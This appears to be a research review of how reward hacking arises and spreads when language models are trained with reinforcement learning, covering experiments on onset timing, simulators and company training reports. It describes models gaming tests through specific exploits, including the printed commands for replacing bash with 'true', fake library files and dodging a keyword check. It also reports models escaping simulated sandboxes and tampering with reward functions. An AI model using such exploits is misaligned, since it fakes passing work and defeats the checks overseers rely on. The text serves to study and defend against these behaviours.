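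The partial credit that Beigi and colleagues used might explain why their model did better, but it can't have rewarded building these hacks piece by piece. A working early exit or a `conftest.py` file that changes every report passes all the tests at once, and a flawed version usually gains nothing. An always-equal object could earn partial credit if a program returned it only for the cases it couldn't solve. Otherwise, the partial credit went to partly correct programs. It may have helped indirectly by keeping the model learning on problems it couldn't yet solve, which would have given it more practice at reading tasks and predicting results.

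These loopholes therefore allowed few cruder versions of a hack that training could reward before the model reached a finished one. A better test of whether training refines hacks gradually would need an exploit that can work partially, such as one that first changes a single result and later changes more. The exploit would also need to depend on details of the harness that no model could have read about beforehand.

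## When a hack takes over a training run

Even a detailed record of one training run can't show how much luck affected when hacking took over, so Deng and colleagues ran the same recipes many times. They logged 325 runs for *SimHack* to try to predict when hacking will take over a run before it starts.

### Ten runs of one recipe

The runs trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems. In 305 of the runs, the model could hack by defining its own `run_tests()`. This environment is nearly the same as the one Wong and colleagues use, including the wording of the prompt. In the other 20 runs, a program earned full reward if it passed the examples printed in the problem statement, so the model could succeed by special-casing those examples. A step normally used 16 problems with 16 rollouts each, so the 75,399 logged steps amount to roughly 19 million rollouts.

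Onset here is the first step at which half of the rollouts are hacks. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight Qwen3-4B recipes ten times. They repeatedly split the ten runs at random into two groups of five and compared the groups' median onsets. The medians differed by 24 percent on average, although the runs differed only by chance. The gap was 45 percent for the recipe that left the most hackable problems until last, and 9 percent for the one that began with the easiest problems. So if a researcher runs two recipes once each and hacking starts 20 percent later in one, that is very weak evidence that the recipe caused the delay.

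The starting hack rate doesn't determine when onset occurs either. All eight recipes began with the same model, and so with the same hack rate, but their onsets differed. Across the project, a higher starting rate did not always mean an earlier onset.

The learning rate seems to have mattered a lot. One of the eight recipes used a learning rate less than half the usual size, and every group of runs with that recipe had exactly the same median onset. When a run never reaches onset, Deng and colleagues record its final step as the onset, so most of these runs probably ended before hacks made up half of the rollouts.

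Onset tended to come earlier with 32 or 64 rollouts per problem than with 16. Deng and colleagues attribute this to earlier discovery. But the number of problems per step appears to have stayed the same, so a step with 64 rollouts per problem used four times as many rollouts as a step with 16. On a problem the model can't solve honestly, the expected push that GRPO gives a rare hack in one step grows with the square root of the group size, so four times the rollouts would only double the push. Onset would then come earlier measured in steps but later measured in rollouts, which would fit the puzzle experiments where small groups made better use of a fixed number of attempts.

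The order of the problems had a large effect on when hacking began. Deng and colleagues compared four ordinary orderings (random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last) with four that they designed by hand and chose with the help of their simulator. Onset came 96.6 percent later on average with the chosen orderings. The models also wrote slightly more correct code before onset, a relative gain of 4.7 percent. The delay relative to random order alone may be smaller, because the ordinary orderings include easiest first, which brought hacking on early.

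This result makes the time to onset a poor guide to how a hack came about. The starting model, the problems and the loophole were the same in all eight cases. Reordering the problems nearly doubled the time to onset, but there is no reason to think it changed which hacks the model could write at the start.

### Starting from one hack in a thousand

In an earlier version of the environment that Wong and colleagues use, working and failed rewrites together made up 0.09 percent of Qwen3-4B's answers before training. At 256 rollouts per step, that is one such answer every four or five steps, or about 18 in the first 80 steps even if training doesn't change the rate. Hacks outnumbered correct solutions after 80 to 100 steps. If a sizable fraction of the early rewrites worked, the hack first appeared long before then, and most of the delay was the time it took to become common.

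The starting rate is uncertain, though, because it could come from a single answer. The test set at that stage had 113 problems with ten answers each, and one answer in 1,130 is 0.09 percent.

In the later version, all ten runs on the hard problems learned to hack, which is some evidence that the hack is discovered early. A hack that depended on one very lucky rollout would probably not have appeared in every run. Many runs would also cross Wong and colleagues' threshold sooner than the one in *SimHack*, because it compares hacks with correct solutions. Their model solves about 35 percent of the problems when hacking breaks out, so hacks can outnumber correct solutions well before they make up half of all rollouts.

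Jessica Li's post for Prime Intellect describes experiments that vary the starting frequency more directly. The "Tuesday" experiment was one of six in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a secret bonus for using a particular word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
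| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Rarer words took longer to spread, but they all spread eventually. This doesn't contradict Deng and colleagues, because Li changed only the word, while Deng and colleagues mostly changed the recipe.

Above one percent, each halving of the starting frequency added about three steps. According to the post, the relationship flattens below one percent, but in the table the number of steps added per halving mostly rises there. Each halving from "midnight" to "ocean" added about 15 steps, and the step from "copper" to "Tuesday", roughly one more halving, added at least 55. The take-off calculation for a rare exploit predicts this kind of increase.

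All the starting frequencies are multiples of one in 640, which suggests that Li measured them on 640 stories. "Tuesday" would then have appeared in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. Counts that small can't establish the true order of the three words, and luck during training could also explain part of the difference.

"Tuesday" may also have spread slowly because it doesn't belong in a story about an ancient forest. A story can easily mention a copper key, and rewarding "copper" had very little effect on the other words that Li tracked. Rewarding "Tuesday" moved the model from fairy tales towards adventure stories. "Iron" became 20 percentage points more common and "seven" 12 points, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. A coding hack that requires changes to the rest of the program might spread slowly for a similar reason, even if it starts out as common as a simpler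 hack.

The difficulty of the honest task also affected how quickly the hack spread. In another set of runs, the model wrote short texts that had to meet up to nine requirements, such as avoiding commas, and the secret word was "silver". The reward was a weighted average of the score on the requirements and the bonus for the word. "Silver" appeared in half of the texts after 38 steps when the model had to meet every requirement to score at all, which it almost never did. This took 47 steps when the only requirement was one the model always met, and 58 and 77 steps in two versions where the score could improve gradually.

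Making the honest task too easy also made hacking spread faster, whereas in Wong and colleagues' coding runs, easier problems made hacking less common. The results probably differ partly because the rewards combine differently. A text that meets every requirement still earns more if it includes "silver", but a correct program already earns full reward, so replacing the tests adds nothing.

### Gradual curves and sudden ones

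In Li's runs with "silver", the word had no cruder version that could earn part of the bonus. Even so, the share of texts containing it stayed near zero for a long stretch, rose to about half over roughly 20 steps, and then leveled off. In a coding run, a curve of this shape could easily be mistaken for a model slowly perfecting a hack.

Li also found that the variation in the hidden reward within groups peaked no more than two steps from the point where half the texts contained the word. This is mostly because a score of one or zero varies most when the two are equally common. The takeover is already under way at that point, so the peak would give a developer little advance warning.

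Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, classify the emergence of hacks as gradual in 67 percent of cases, sudden in 24 percent and intermittent in 9 percent. These figures may not apply to language models, because they come from conventional reinforcement learning agents that played Atari games, controlled simulated robots or moved around small grids.

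The method doesn't support the percentages. The paper gives no rule for telling a gradual curve from a sudden one, and doesn't state how many runs the percentages cover. It reports 15,247 episodes across 15 environments, five algorithms and ten random seeds. If every combination was run, that is about 20 episodes per run, yet the paper reports that hacking emerges between episodes 200 and 800. Experts labelled only 2,156 of the episodes. The others counted as hacking if at least three of the paper's own six detectors flagged them, and Shihab and colleagues warn that this is circular. Even if the percentages were sound, they would describe how the hack rate rose and couldn't show whether one hack developed from another.

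Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, offer a better comparison from conventional agents. They built four environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability, for example by changing model size. More capable agents usually earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, behaviour changed sharply at a certain capability level, and the true reward fell steeply. This suggests that agents below a capability threshold cannot use some exploits. But the study compared agents of different ability, so an agent above the threshold could still have developed its exploit gradually during training.

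### A simulator with three kinds of behaviour

*SimHack* treats each rollout as correct, a hack or "other", which covers everything that fails honestly. The simulator works as follows:

1. For each problem, it takes the starting model's probability of each kind of behaviour, which Deng and colleagues estimate from 1,024 rollouts per problem in the test-rewriting environment.
2. It converts these into two log-odds, one for correct against other and one for hack against other. Each gets an offset, which starts at zero and represents everything that training has changed.
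3. At each step, it takes the problems that the recipe schedules, draws the planned number of rollouts at random from the current probabilities, and scores each one relative to its group, as GRPO does.
4. It uses these scores to update the offsets for every problem, including those not in the current batch.
5. It repeats this to the end of the run, and then simulates the whole run again, 100 times per recipe, to get a range of onsets.

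Leaving out a term that smooths the updates, the fourth step is

Δₜ₊₁ = (1 + ηAₜ)Δₜ + ηbₜ

where Δ is the offset for one behaviour on one problem and η follows the learning rate. The additive part, b, moves the offset by an amount that depends on the batch. The multiplicative part, A, enlarges or shrinks whatever change has already built up.

Suppose the model solves a problem 20 percent of the time and hacks it 0.1 percent of the time, and the additive part raises the hack's offset by 0.1 at every step. If nothing else changes, the hack rate is 0.7 percent at step 20, 5 percent at step 40 and 29 percent at step 60, and it passes one half at step 70. If the multiplicative part also enlarges the offset by 2 percent per step, the hack rate passes one half at step 44. In the simulator, both parts vary from step to step because they depend on which rollouts it samples.

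An update from one problem can also change the model's behaviour on others. With two behaviours on each of 992 problems, a full table of these effects would have almost four million entries. The simulator instead learns two short lists of numbers for each behaviour on each problem, one for how strongly it affects others and one for how it responds to them. It computes each effect from the first list of the behaviour causing it and the second list of the behaviour affected. A hack on one problem can therefore make hacks more likely on problems where the model has never tried one, and correct solutions can also change the hack rate on other problems.

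These links should matter more for a rewrite that works on every problem than for the 26 kinds of loophole in EleutherAI's problems.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe. They then measured the larger model's starting probabilities and used the simulator to predict its onset under all eight recipes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average, and the predicted and actual orders of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85. The recipe with the low learning rate, where the error was zero, lowers that average slightly, and the average error for the other seven was 12.9 percent. By comparison, using five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five gave an error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67.

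The simulator predicted unusually early onsets less well. Its estimate of the step by which a fifth of the runs had started hacking was barely better than an estimate from five real runs. A developer who wants to avoid an unlucky run would care more about this figure than the median.

### What the simulator shows, and what the label hides

The simulator uses a fixed rule, with chance deciding which rollouts occur, and predicts roughly when hacks reach half of all rollouts. It includes no moment of insight and no improvement in the hack, so its success is good evidence that a takeover needs neither. It also worked when Deng and colleagues fitted it to a much smaller model, which would be surprising if the larger model's takeover had depended on inventing a cleverer hack.

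The simulator can't show where the hack came from, because it makes every hack possible from the first step. Sampling 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 problems gives about a million rollouts, roughly 20 times as many as a 200-step run, so almost any hack common enough to matter would appear in the sample. Where no hack appears, the simulator still gives it a small positive probability.

It also can't detect one form of hack turning into another. In the test-rewriting runs, the label "hack" covers three cases: the model's own test function passes code that fails the real tests, is harmful but doesn't benefit the code, or is harmful alongside a correct solution. A test function counts as harmful if it accepts a placeholder that returns 0, rejects the reference solution, or is strictly weaker than the real tests. There are typically dozens of real tests, so a correct program with two accurate tests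 of its own would usually count as a hack.

This matters because the most plausible graded path in the Qwen runs starts with such programs and ends with a test function that checks nothing. *SimHack* counts every stage as a hack, so the model could move along the whole path without changing class. Most of the early rewrites that Wu and Tang describe would also count as hacks, and the classification would not show the later change from assertions to `print` statements.

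A combined exploit rate can hide the order in which different types of exploit appear. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, which involved no reward, the rate across all the exploit types tested rose from 0.03 percent at step 1 to 1.1 percent at step 25, 6.6 percent at step 44 and 35 percent at step 76. The simpler exploits came first. For four of the more complicated types, EleutherAI saw no exploits up to step 15, but the rate was 33 percent at step 76.

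If hacks improved during the *SimHack* runs, the fitted numbers might already reflect the improvement. A failed rewrite earns half a point for compiling, while a working one earns 3.5. If most early hacks failed and most later ones worked, the average reward for a hack would rise over the run, and the simulator could reproduce the resulting acceleration with a stronger multiplicative part. The simulator could therefore fit the runs well whether or not the hacks improved.

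The logs could settle this, because Deng and colleagues recorded the rollout text as well as the labels and plan to release the data. Wong and colleagues have listed the main forms that rewritten tests take, from wrong tests that match a wrong solution to a bare `return`. Someone could count each form over time and check whether the cruder ones became common first and then declined.

### How special-casing overtook ordinary mistakes

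In the 20 runs that rewarded passing the visible examples, ordinary wrong programs were more common at first, but special-casing later overtook them. These runs come closest to showing a change within the class.

The hack rate is a poor guide to when a hack takes over, because of how these runs define a hack. A program counts as one if it passes every example and none of the hidden tests. An honest program can also do this by bad luck, so the count may include honest programs. A program that special-cases the examples is classed as "other" if its default answer happens to be right for one hidden test.

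Deng and colleagues print programs from the three problems whose hacks, according to the simulator, most encouraged hacking on other problems. Only the program for colouring a grid, which returns stored answers for three grid sizes, is plainly special-casing. Another is supposed to find the fewest copy and paste operations that turn one letter into n letters. It returns n, or 0 when n is 1, which is correct for every prime number and wrong for nearly everything else. The third is supposed to join several strings into the alphabetically last result, choosing which strings to reverse and where to cut. It reverses everything, which gives the right answer, "zyxcba", for LeetCode's own example of "abc" and "xyz".

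These programs could be stages in a gradual development from honest mistakes to a crude hack. The string program looks like a poor attempt at the task, the copy and paste program fits a simple formula to the examples, and the grid program stores the answers without attempting the task. Logs showing that these forms became common in that order would support gradual development, but the order is unknown because Deng and colleagues ranked the problems by their influence on other problems, not by date.

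Special-casing could also have taken over without developing from the mistakes. Suppose 99 percent of rollouts are ordinary attempts, of which 20 percent are correct and another 10 percent are wrong but happen to fit the examples. The remaining one percent are special-cased and always pass. Lucky mistakes are then about ten times as common as special-casing among the programs that pass only the examples. But training favours special-casing from the start, because special-cased programs always pass while ordinary attempts pass only 30 percent of the time.

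The model also learns little it can reuse from a lucky mistake, since reversing every string doesn't help it colour a grid. Training can reinforce special-casing as a single habit across hundreds of different problems, whereas rewarding a lucky mistake mostly reinforces the details of that mistake.

The prompt gave the starting model unusually strong encouragement to write special-cased programs. It includes instructions to write "the most minimalist" code, to pass the examples shown, and, at the end, to make the code as easy as possible. It also includes a statement that correctness will count, so special-casing still breaks the instructions, but not by much. Some special-casing before training is therefore unsurprising, and it more likely became dominant later because an existing habit spread than because the model refined its programs in stages until they were special-cased.

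## Large open models trained on many different loopholes

In most of the runs so far, a single trick worked on every problem, so training rewarded only that hack. To get more varied hacking, Yudelson and Ivanov built environments in which they expected no single trick to work everywhere. They trained two large open models in these environments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, using only reinforcement learning and never telling either model that hacks existed.

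### The tasks and the hacks

Some of the environments adapt existing coding tasks, and others are new. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reuses several of the environments with a smaller model and describes the tasks.

| Environment | Task | Main hacks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Fixer | Fix a bug in a real Python repository | Configuring the test framework to skip every test |
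| AE-Env | Rewrite a class from a library without using the library, which is still installed | Importing the original class and wrapping it with almost no new code |
| Bash-IOI | Solve olympiad programming problems with visible, sometimes editable test cases | The hacks that the researchers had planned for |
| Synthetic tasks | Write various programs, which shell commands then test | Many different ones |

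The synthetic tasks produced the widest range of hacks because they test programs in different ways. They share only the rule that each test is a command that returns exit code zero if and only if the test passes. Kimi's most common hack was hardcoding the expected outputs. GPT-OSS mostly overwrote the tests or their data, or read the expected output from a file and printed it, sometimes after working out which test was running.

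The rarer hacks were more inventive. On a task that asked for a compression algorithm, a model saved the uncompressed data in a file and returned a short string as the "compressed" version, and its decompressor then read the file. Another hack was to write a file called `numpy.py`, which Python loads instead of the real NumPy numerical library. Models also changed the code that Python runs whenever it starts, and when a test measured speed, they computed the answers before the timer started. They also created objects that compare as equal to anything and made programs exit early.

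Both models found their first hacks fairly easily. By contrast, EleutherAI's Qwen models barely learned to hack, and GPT-OSS 120b didn't learn to hack in the runs by Golechha and colleagues, even from documents about hacks. Knowledge of hacks is therefore unlikely to be the main difference. The most common hacks here require only reading and writing files, which a coding agent does all the time, so they were probably much more frequent at the start of training than a `conftest.py` trick would be.

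The two models also differed in how they reasoned. In most of its hacking rollouts, GPT-OSS first thought about how to solve the problem, then wrote something like "but we can cheat" and considered possible hacks at length. Yudelson and Ivanov never saw Kimi write that it would cheat, although some of its hacks took effort. In one rollout, it built the forbidden word "importlib" from two pieces to get past a check that searched the code for it.

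Kimi started out less likely to hack, and the researchers had more trouble finding good training settings for it. It never found a hack on SWE-Fixer.

### Replacing the shell

On many of the synthetic tasks, a model could neither overwrite the tests nor special-case them. Yudelson and Ivanov expected that a model would have to reason about each of these tasks to get around the tests. But GPT-OSS learned to replace bash, the shell that ran the test commands, with a dummy program that always returns exit code zero.

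The hack can be very short. On a typical Linux system, two commands are enough:

```bash
rm /bin/bash
cp /bin/true /bin/bash
```

An agent can make tests appear to pass by replacing bash with `true`, a standard program that does nothing and returns an exit code of zero, which signals success. When the harness later uses bash to run a test, it receives that code and records a pass, although no test has run. The agent needs permission to change system files, which developers often give to agents working in disposable containers. If the agent's own commands also go through bash, the replacement has to be its last action, because every later command would do nothing.

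Both models learned to replace the shell, a hack that worked on every synthetic task, but it did not become dominant in either. Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have in a longer run. That would fit the calculations for a rare exploit, because overwriting the tests already earned full reward on many tasks and replacing the shell had an advantage only on the others. They could not simply continue the GPT-OSS run to find out, because the model had begun to write random tokens in a small fraction of rollouts, and they discarded that last part of the run.

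Several of the other hacks look like earlier forms of this one. Overwriting a test file changes the result of one task. A false `numpy.py` affects every test that uses the library. Changing Python's start-up code or replacing the Python interpreter, which the models also did, affects every test that runs Python, and replacing bash affects all the synthetic tests. In each case, the agent puts its own file where the harness expects another. Each step works on more tasks than the one before, so it would earn more reward on average. If the hacks became common in this order, they would form a graded path.

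However, this order ranks the hacks by how many tests they affect. Yudelson and Ivanov don't say when each hack appeared, or give counts that would show whether one declined as another spread. A model that can write any of these files could also write the last one without writing the others first.

The whole progression may also have taken place within a single rollout. In the training environments, the models tried one strategy after another until they found a hack that worked. GPT-OSS could have tried to overwrite a test, failed, tried a fake library, and finally replaced the shell. The attempts in the transcript would then go from crude to elaborate, but this would still be a jump, because the failed attempts would have received no reward.

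Later rollouts might not show those failed attempts either. Yudelson and Ivanov used a slight length penalty, so a rollout that went straight to the working hack would score a little better than one that searched for it again, and after enough training the logs would mostly contain the finished hack.

GPT-OSS may also have recalled the idea of replacing the shell. Programmers who test shell scripts often substitute a dummy command for a real one, and the model's training data probably included examples. Nobody has reported how often the original GPT-OSS 120b replaces the shell on these tasks.

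To decide between these accounts, a researcher would need the full transcript of the first rollout that replaced an executable, and a count of each type of hack at every step in each environment. The counts would show whether the narrower hacks were earning reward on the same tasks before that rollout. Some of this evidence may be recoverable, because Yudelson and Ivanov released some intermediate checkpoints and share the environment code on request. Sampling those checkpoints on the same tasks would show roughly when each hack became common, but not when it first occurred.

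### What a log by type of hack can show

A record of this kind exists for a much simpler environment. ceselder, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, published *Qwen3-14B reward hacking sampler checkpoints*, which contains 98 checkpoints from a run meant to produce hacking and the rates of two hacks throughout that run. The first hack changes the tests so that failing cases are skipped. The second removes the line that prints a failure message, so the program that reads the output detects only passes. Each step had 512 rollouts.

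| Step | Average reward | Pass | Change the tests | Remove the failure message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.26 | 80% | 27% | 1% |
| 45 | 1.38 | 92% | 61% | 0% |
| 80 | 1.43 | 93% | 23% | 0% |
| 85 | 1.43 | 92% | 12% | 8% |
| 89 | 1.48 | 100% | 14% | 43% |
| 92 | 1.41 | 99% | 0% | 94% |

These results fit the refinement account less well than they first appear to. That account predicts that a crude hack gives way to a more effective one, but the second hack was present in about five rollouts at step 9, long before the first hack, changing the tests, reached its peak. The first hack had fallen from 61 to 23 percent by step 80, when the second was at zero. The pass rate stayed above 90 percent, so other passing programs, perhaps honest ones, had replaced most of the first hack before the second became common.

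The average reward was no higher at step 92 than at step 80, although it rose briefly in between. So the later hack seems more likely to have been a rare one that spread late than one that developed out of its predecessor. A connection is still possible, since a rate that rounds to zero could include two rollouts per step, and the few early cases might be labelling errors. The two hacks are also similar enough that practice with one could have made the other more likely. Someone could check this by reading samples from the checkpoints between steps 9 and 85.

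From step 95 until the run ended, the model wrote gibberish and earned almost no reward, which ceselder links to a high learning rate and the lack of a penalty for drifting from the original model.

### A staircase built by the researchers

Yudelson and Ivanov used a curriculum to encourage exploration. They also changed the mix of environments during training because the models mastered some sooner than others. If the easily hacked tasks came first, the researchers may have supplied the intermediate steps themselves, as Denison and colleagues did with their 2024 curriculum.

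These steps can include the decision to look for a hack at all, as well as simpler versions of the final hack. GPT-OSS often wrote this decision out. If easy tasks reward the decision and make it common, the model also replaces the shell more often, by the same arithmetic as for a two-part exploit, even though it has become no better at thinking of that hack. The willingness to hack would then have grown through rewarded steps, while the hack itself could still have appeared all at once.

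Counting phrases such as "let's cheat" at each step would test this for GPT-OSS. If the phrases became common on the easy tasks before anyone saw a replaced shell on the hard ones, the curriculum probably helped. A run with the same tasks in random order would be a stronger test, but Yudelson and Ivanov don't report one. Deng and colleagues found that problem order affects when hacking takes over in a different environment.

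A different experiment by Khursheed and colleagues shows a behaviour spreading from a very low starting rate when training also rewards milder versions of it. They rewarded GPT-OSS 20b for answering harmful requests, but only if the user claimed to be one of its graders. Before training, the model gave no harmful answer to any of 313 test requests. Midway through training, it answered up to a third of them even without the claim. After 150 steps, the behaviour had narrowed to the cases that earned reward, and the model answered 96 percent of the requests with the claim and under 1 percent without it. The training data included borderline requests that the model could answer more readily, and the judge scored how fully each answer met the request. Either could have helped the model move gradually towards harmful answers, though the researchers did not test training without them. This is not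 reward hacking, because the reward was for exactly this behaviour, but a hack could spread in the same way.

Companies might build a similar staircase without meaning to. A large collection of coding tasks will contain some flaws that are easy to exploit and some that are hard. Developers often drop tasks on which a model always succeeds, since they no longer produce differences in reward. If the model succeeds by hacking, the remaining tasks are those where its current hacks fail, so it needs a new hack to exploit them. Yudelson and Ivanov consider it plausible that companies will train on many public environments without filtering them well enough.

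### A toolkit or a drive

After training, both models tried to hack more often in unfamiliar environments, and succeeded more often. These environments included ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task and a program can pass only by cheating, and a chess game against the strong program Stockfish in which a model can cheat. Yudelson and Ivanov used a task about speeding up parallel computations to see whether a model would take more processors than it was allowed. The model hacked more as training went on, but mainly by doing long calculations in advance and reusing the results while the timer ran. They had not expected this hack there, but it may not have been new to the model, because they also list precomputed answers among the hacks from training.

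In other environments, the models did much worse than the researchers expected. They often stopped after trying the first exploit they thought of, or misunderstood what would earn reward. In a maze task, the model could have searched the file system for the reward function and noticed that it was easy to game. It rarely did this, but when it did, it gamed the function successfully. In a number-guessing task, the two models rarely explored enough to find the best-rewarded action, though both chose it once they did.

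Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned specific strategies, such as returning the expected output from a test file, and a mild preference for these over honest work. If the models had learned a general drive to get reward, hacking should have increased fairly evenly wherever a score could be gamed. In a partly similar result, EleutherAI found that fine-tuning on examples mostly made its models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, with a few exceptions, such as replacing a function with a mock version.

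If the toolkit reading is right, an elaborate hack is more likely to be an old technique applied to a new target than the product of a general search for reward. Replacing the shell resembles replacing a test file, which fits this reading, but the evidence for the reading comes from other environments.

The researchers also list reasons their runs might not have produced a general drive even if such training can. They may not have trained for long enough, or with enough different settings and random seeds. Nearly all their tasks were software engineering, and the models hacked far more on those tasks than on others. The length penalty may have discouraged exploration, and the models may have been too weak to learn a general strategy. These explanations are hard to distinguish from the toolkit reading, because a half-learned drive would also give uneven results.

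Another test gives some reason to think that GPT-OSS learned more than a set of tricks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants. The researchers used synthetic documents to teach one copy of a model that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while another authority, such as the user, prefers ordinary loops. They taught a second copy the reverse. The difference in how often the two copies write list comprehensions measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

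The researchers applied this to a hacking version of GPT-OSS 120b from Redwood Research, apparently the one that Yudelson and Ivanov trained. The difference averaged 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A collection of tricks for passing tests can't easily explain this increase, since neither kind of loop helps a program to pass. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the difference grew far less for the Kimi hacker. We would expect this if Kimi had learned hacking less thoroughly.

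The two results are compatible. Højmark and colleagues told the model what the grader would reward, whereas in the maze the model had to find this out itself. GPT-OSS may have become much more responsive to graders without becoming much better at searching for flaws in them. Since the comparison covers only the original model and a trained one, it can't show whether this responsiveness developed before or after the more elaborate hacks.

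Neither model became more misaligned in other ways. On six tests from the 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which cover behaviour such as sabotage, scores stayed near zero except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Yudelson and Ivanov consider several explanations, including the variety of their tasks and the absence of documents that present hacking as a single trait. They doubt that these models are immune, because both became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples instead.

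### Rules against hacking

Instructions not to hack had little lasting effect. Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov added a prompt that forbade reward hacking in the strongest terms. Reward and hacking both fell briefly, then rose again. The models never mentioned the prompt in the transcripts the researchers read.

Khursheed and colleagues tried to teach GPT-OSS 20b beforehand never to game an evaluation. They used character training, which teaches a model to follow a written constitution, and made this one of the constitution's five rules. The training combined synthetic documents, fine-tuning on examples, and 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which another language model judged whether the answers followed the rules. One version of the constitution justified the rules by appeal to a deeper value, and another simply assigned them.

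The researchers then trained the original model and the character-trained ones on a subset of the hackable environments. Each run had 50 steps of 40 tasks, with eight rollouts per task, or 16,000 rollouts in all. They measured hacking on ImpossibleBench, where they instructed the model to stop and report any faulty test.

On the set of short programming problems, the original model's hack rate rose from 3 to 38 percent. The rate for the model with assigned rules rose from about 0.5 to 52 percent, and the rate for the model with justified rules reached 13 percent. Khursheed and colleagues find that the two models with rules differ no more than repeated runs of the same model do. Mixing in further training on the constitution, in an amount equal to about a quarter of the text the model produced at each step, did not reduce hacking on these problems.

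Before training on the hackable environments, the character-trained models hacked about as often as the original on the benchmark's other set of tasks, which involve fixing bugs in real repositories, so character training did not delay hacking there by making the first hacks rarer. The rule did reduce hacking on simple written tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by how many grateful phrases it contains. On these tasks, the character-trained models still hacked about half as often as the original after training on the hackable environments. The rule therefore seems to have had the least influence on the kind of work where the models were about to practise hacking.

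A control run shows that the loopholes mattered. Khursheed and colleagues gave the two character-trained models 50 training steps on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, restoring the test files before grading so that editing them earned no reward. The models then hacked in only 0.5 and 6.4 percent of cases on the short programming problems.

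## What companies report from their own training runs

Companies train coding agents on far more rollouts than most researchers can afford, in environments with accidental loopholes rather than planted ones. For example, Xiaomi used about 25,000 rollouts per training step for the models in *MiMo-V2.6*, more than Khursheed and colleagues used in a whole run. If elaborate hacks develop from crude ones in practice, it should happen in runs like these. But companies rarely publish their logs, and they choose which incidents to describe.

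### Three days of training undone

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) gives some of the most specific dates. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It suspects that flawed training environments contributed.

The earliest case in the post is Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from February 2025 whose tendency to hack went unnoticed until late in training. The hacking could have spread early in the run without anyone looking for it, because Anthropic has been building tools to monitor what its models learn in reinforcement learning only since Sonnet 3.7. Liu and Hu (2026), who compiled the passages on reward hacking from 13 Anthropic model cards, also date the company's first automated classifier to that model.

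In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it later released only to selected partners. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even when the prompt mentioned no reviewer. It also filled its answers with disclaimers and caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared, changed the environments, and resumed training.

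The caveats fit the definition of a graded path fairly well. An answer with one justified caveat is more honest than an answer with none, and a grader should reward it. If the same grader gives slightly more reward for each further caveat, needed or not, training will favour longer and longer lists. This is a guess about the grader, because Anthropic doesn't say how the reward varied with the number of caveats. The grader may instead have rewarded one particular kind of disclaimer, which long lists were more likely to contain.

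Even if training did increase the number of caveats gradually, rewarding each increase, the method stayed the same and required no better understanding of the grader. A model could keep adding caveats in this way without getting any closer to replacing a shell or changing a test report.

The notes to the reviewer spread differently. Anthropic traces them to environments where the prompt did mention a reviewer, so a note explaining a design decision was reasonable and may well have improved the score. The model then wrote the same kind of note in other tasks. The habit of switching tools spread in a similar way in the puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues.

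It is unclear whether the notes increased the reward on the new tasks. A comment addressed to the reviewer might raise the score given by a language model that grades code, but it doesn't affect test results. If only tests scored those tasks, the notes spread there without increasing the reward, and we can't count them as a rewarded step towards a hack.

The rollback doesn't show when the habits began, because a checkpoint saved before they became common may still produce them occasionally. Beigi and colleagues saw hacking return quickly from such a low rate once they reopened the loopholes. If Anthropic had resumed training from its checkpoint several times with the environments unchanged, it could have seen whether the habits always returned at about the same time or whether their return depended on chance. It changed the environments instead, which was sensible but made that comparison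 impossible.

### Flawed environments

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and overhauled the software behind them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its training mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. That figure covers all of these problems, so the share of environments that a model could hack is unknown. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

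Anthropic has found that two kinds of environment contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour: those in which a model can cheat, and those whose tasks it can't complete without cheating. The harm from impossible tasks fits the earlier calculations, in which training reinforces a hack most strongly when no honest attempt can pass. (Anthropic may use a different algorithm from GRPO, but most algorithms of this type compare a rollout with some average.)

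Anthropic trained a model from its large Opus class on 80 such environments to see how they would affect it. The company's models had hacked some of these environments during real training runs, and its reviewers had found the others hackable. Anthropic then tested the model in simulations where another language model invented the results of every action. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.

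The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the training caused the change, but it shows little about the stages in between. The post doesn't report hack rates for the run or the order in which the model learned its exploits. Tampering with a reward function is more elaborate than special-casing a test, but the model did it in an evaluation after training and could have produced it in a single attempt.

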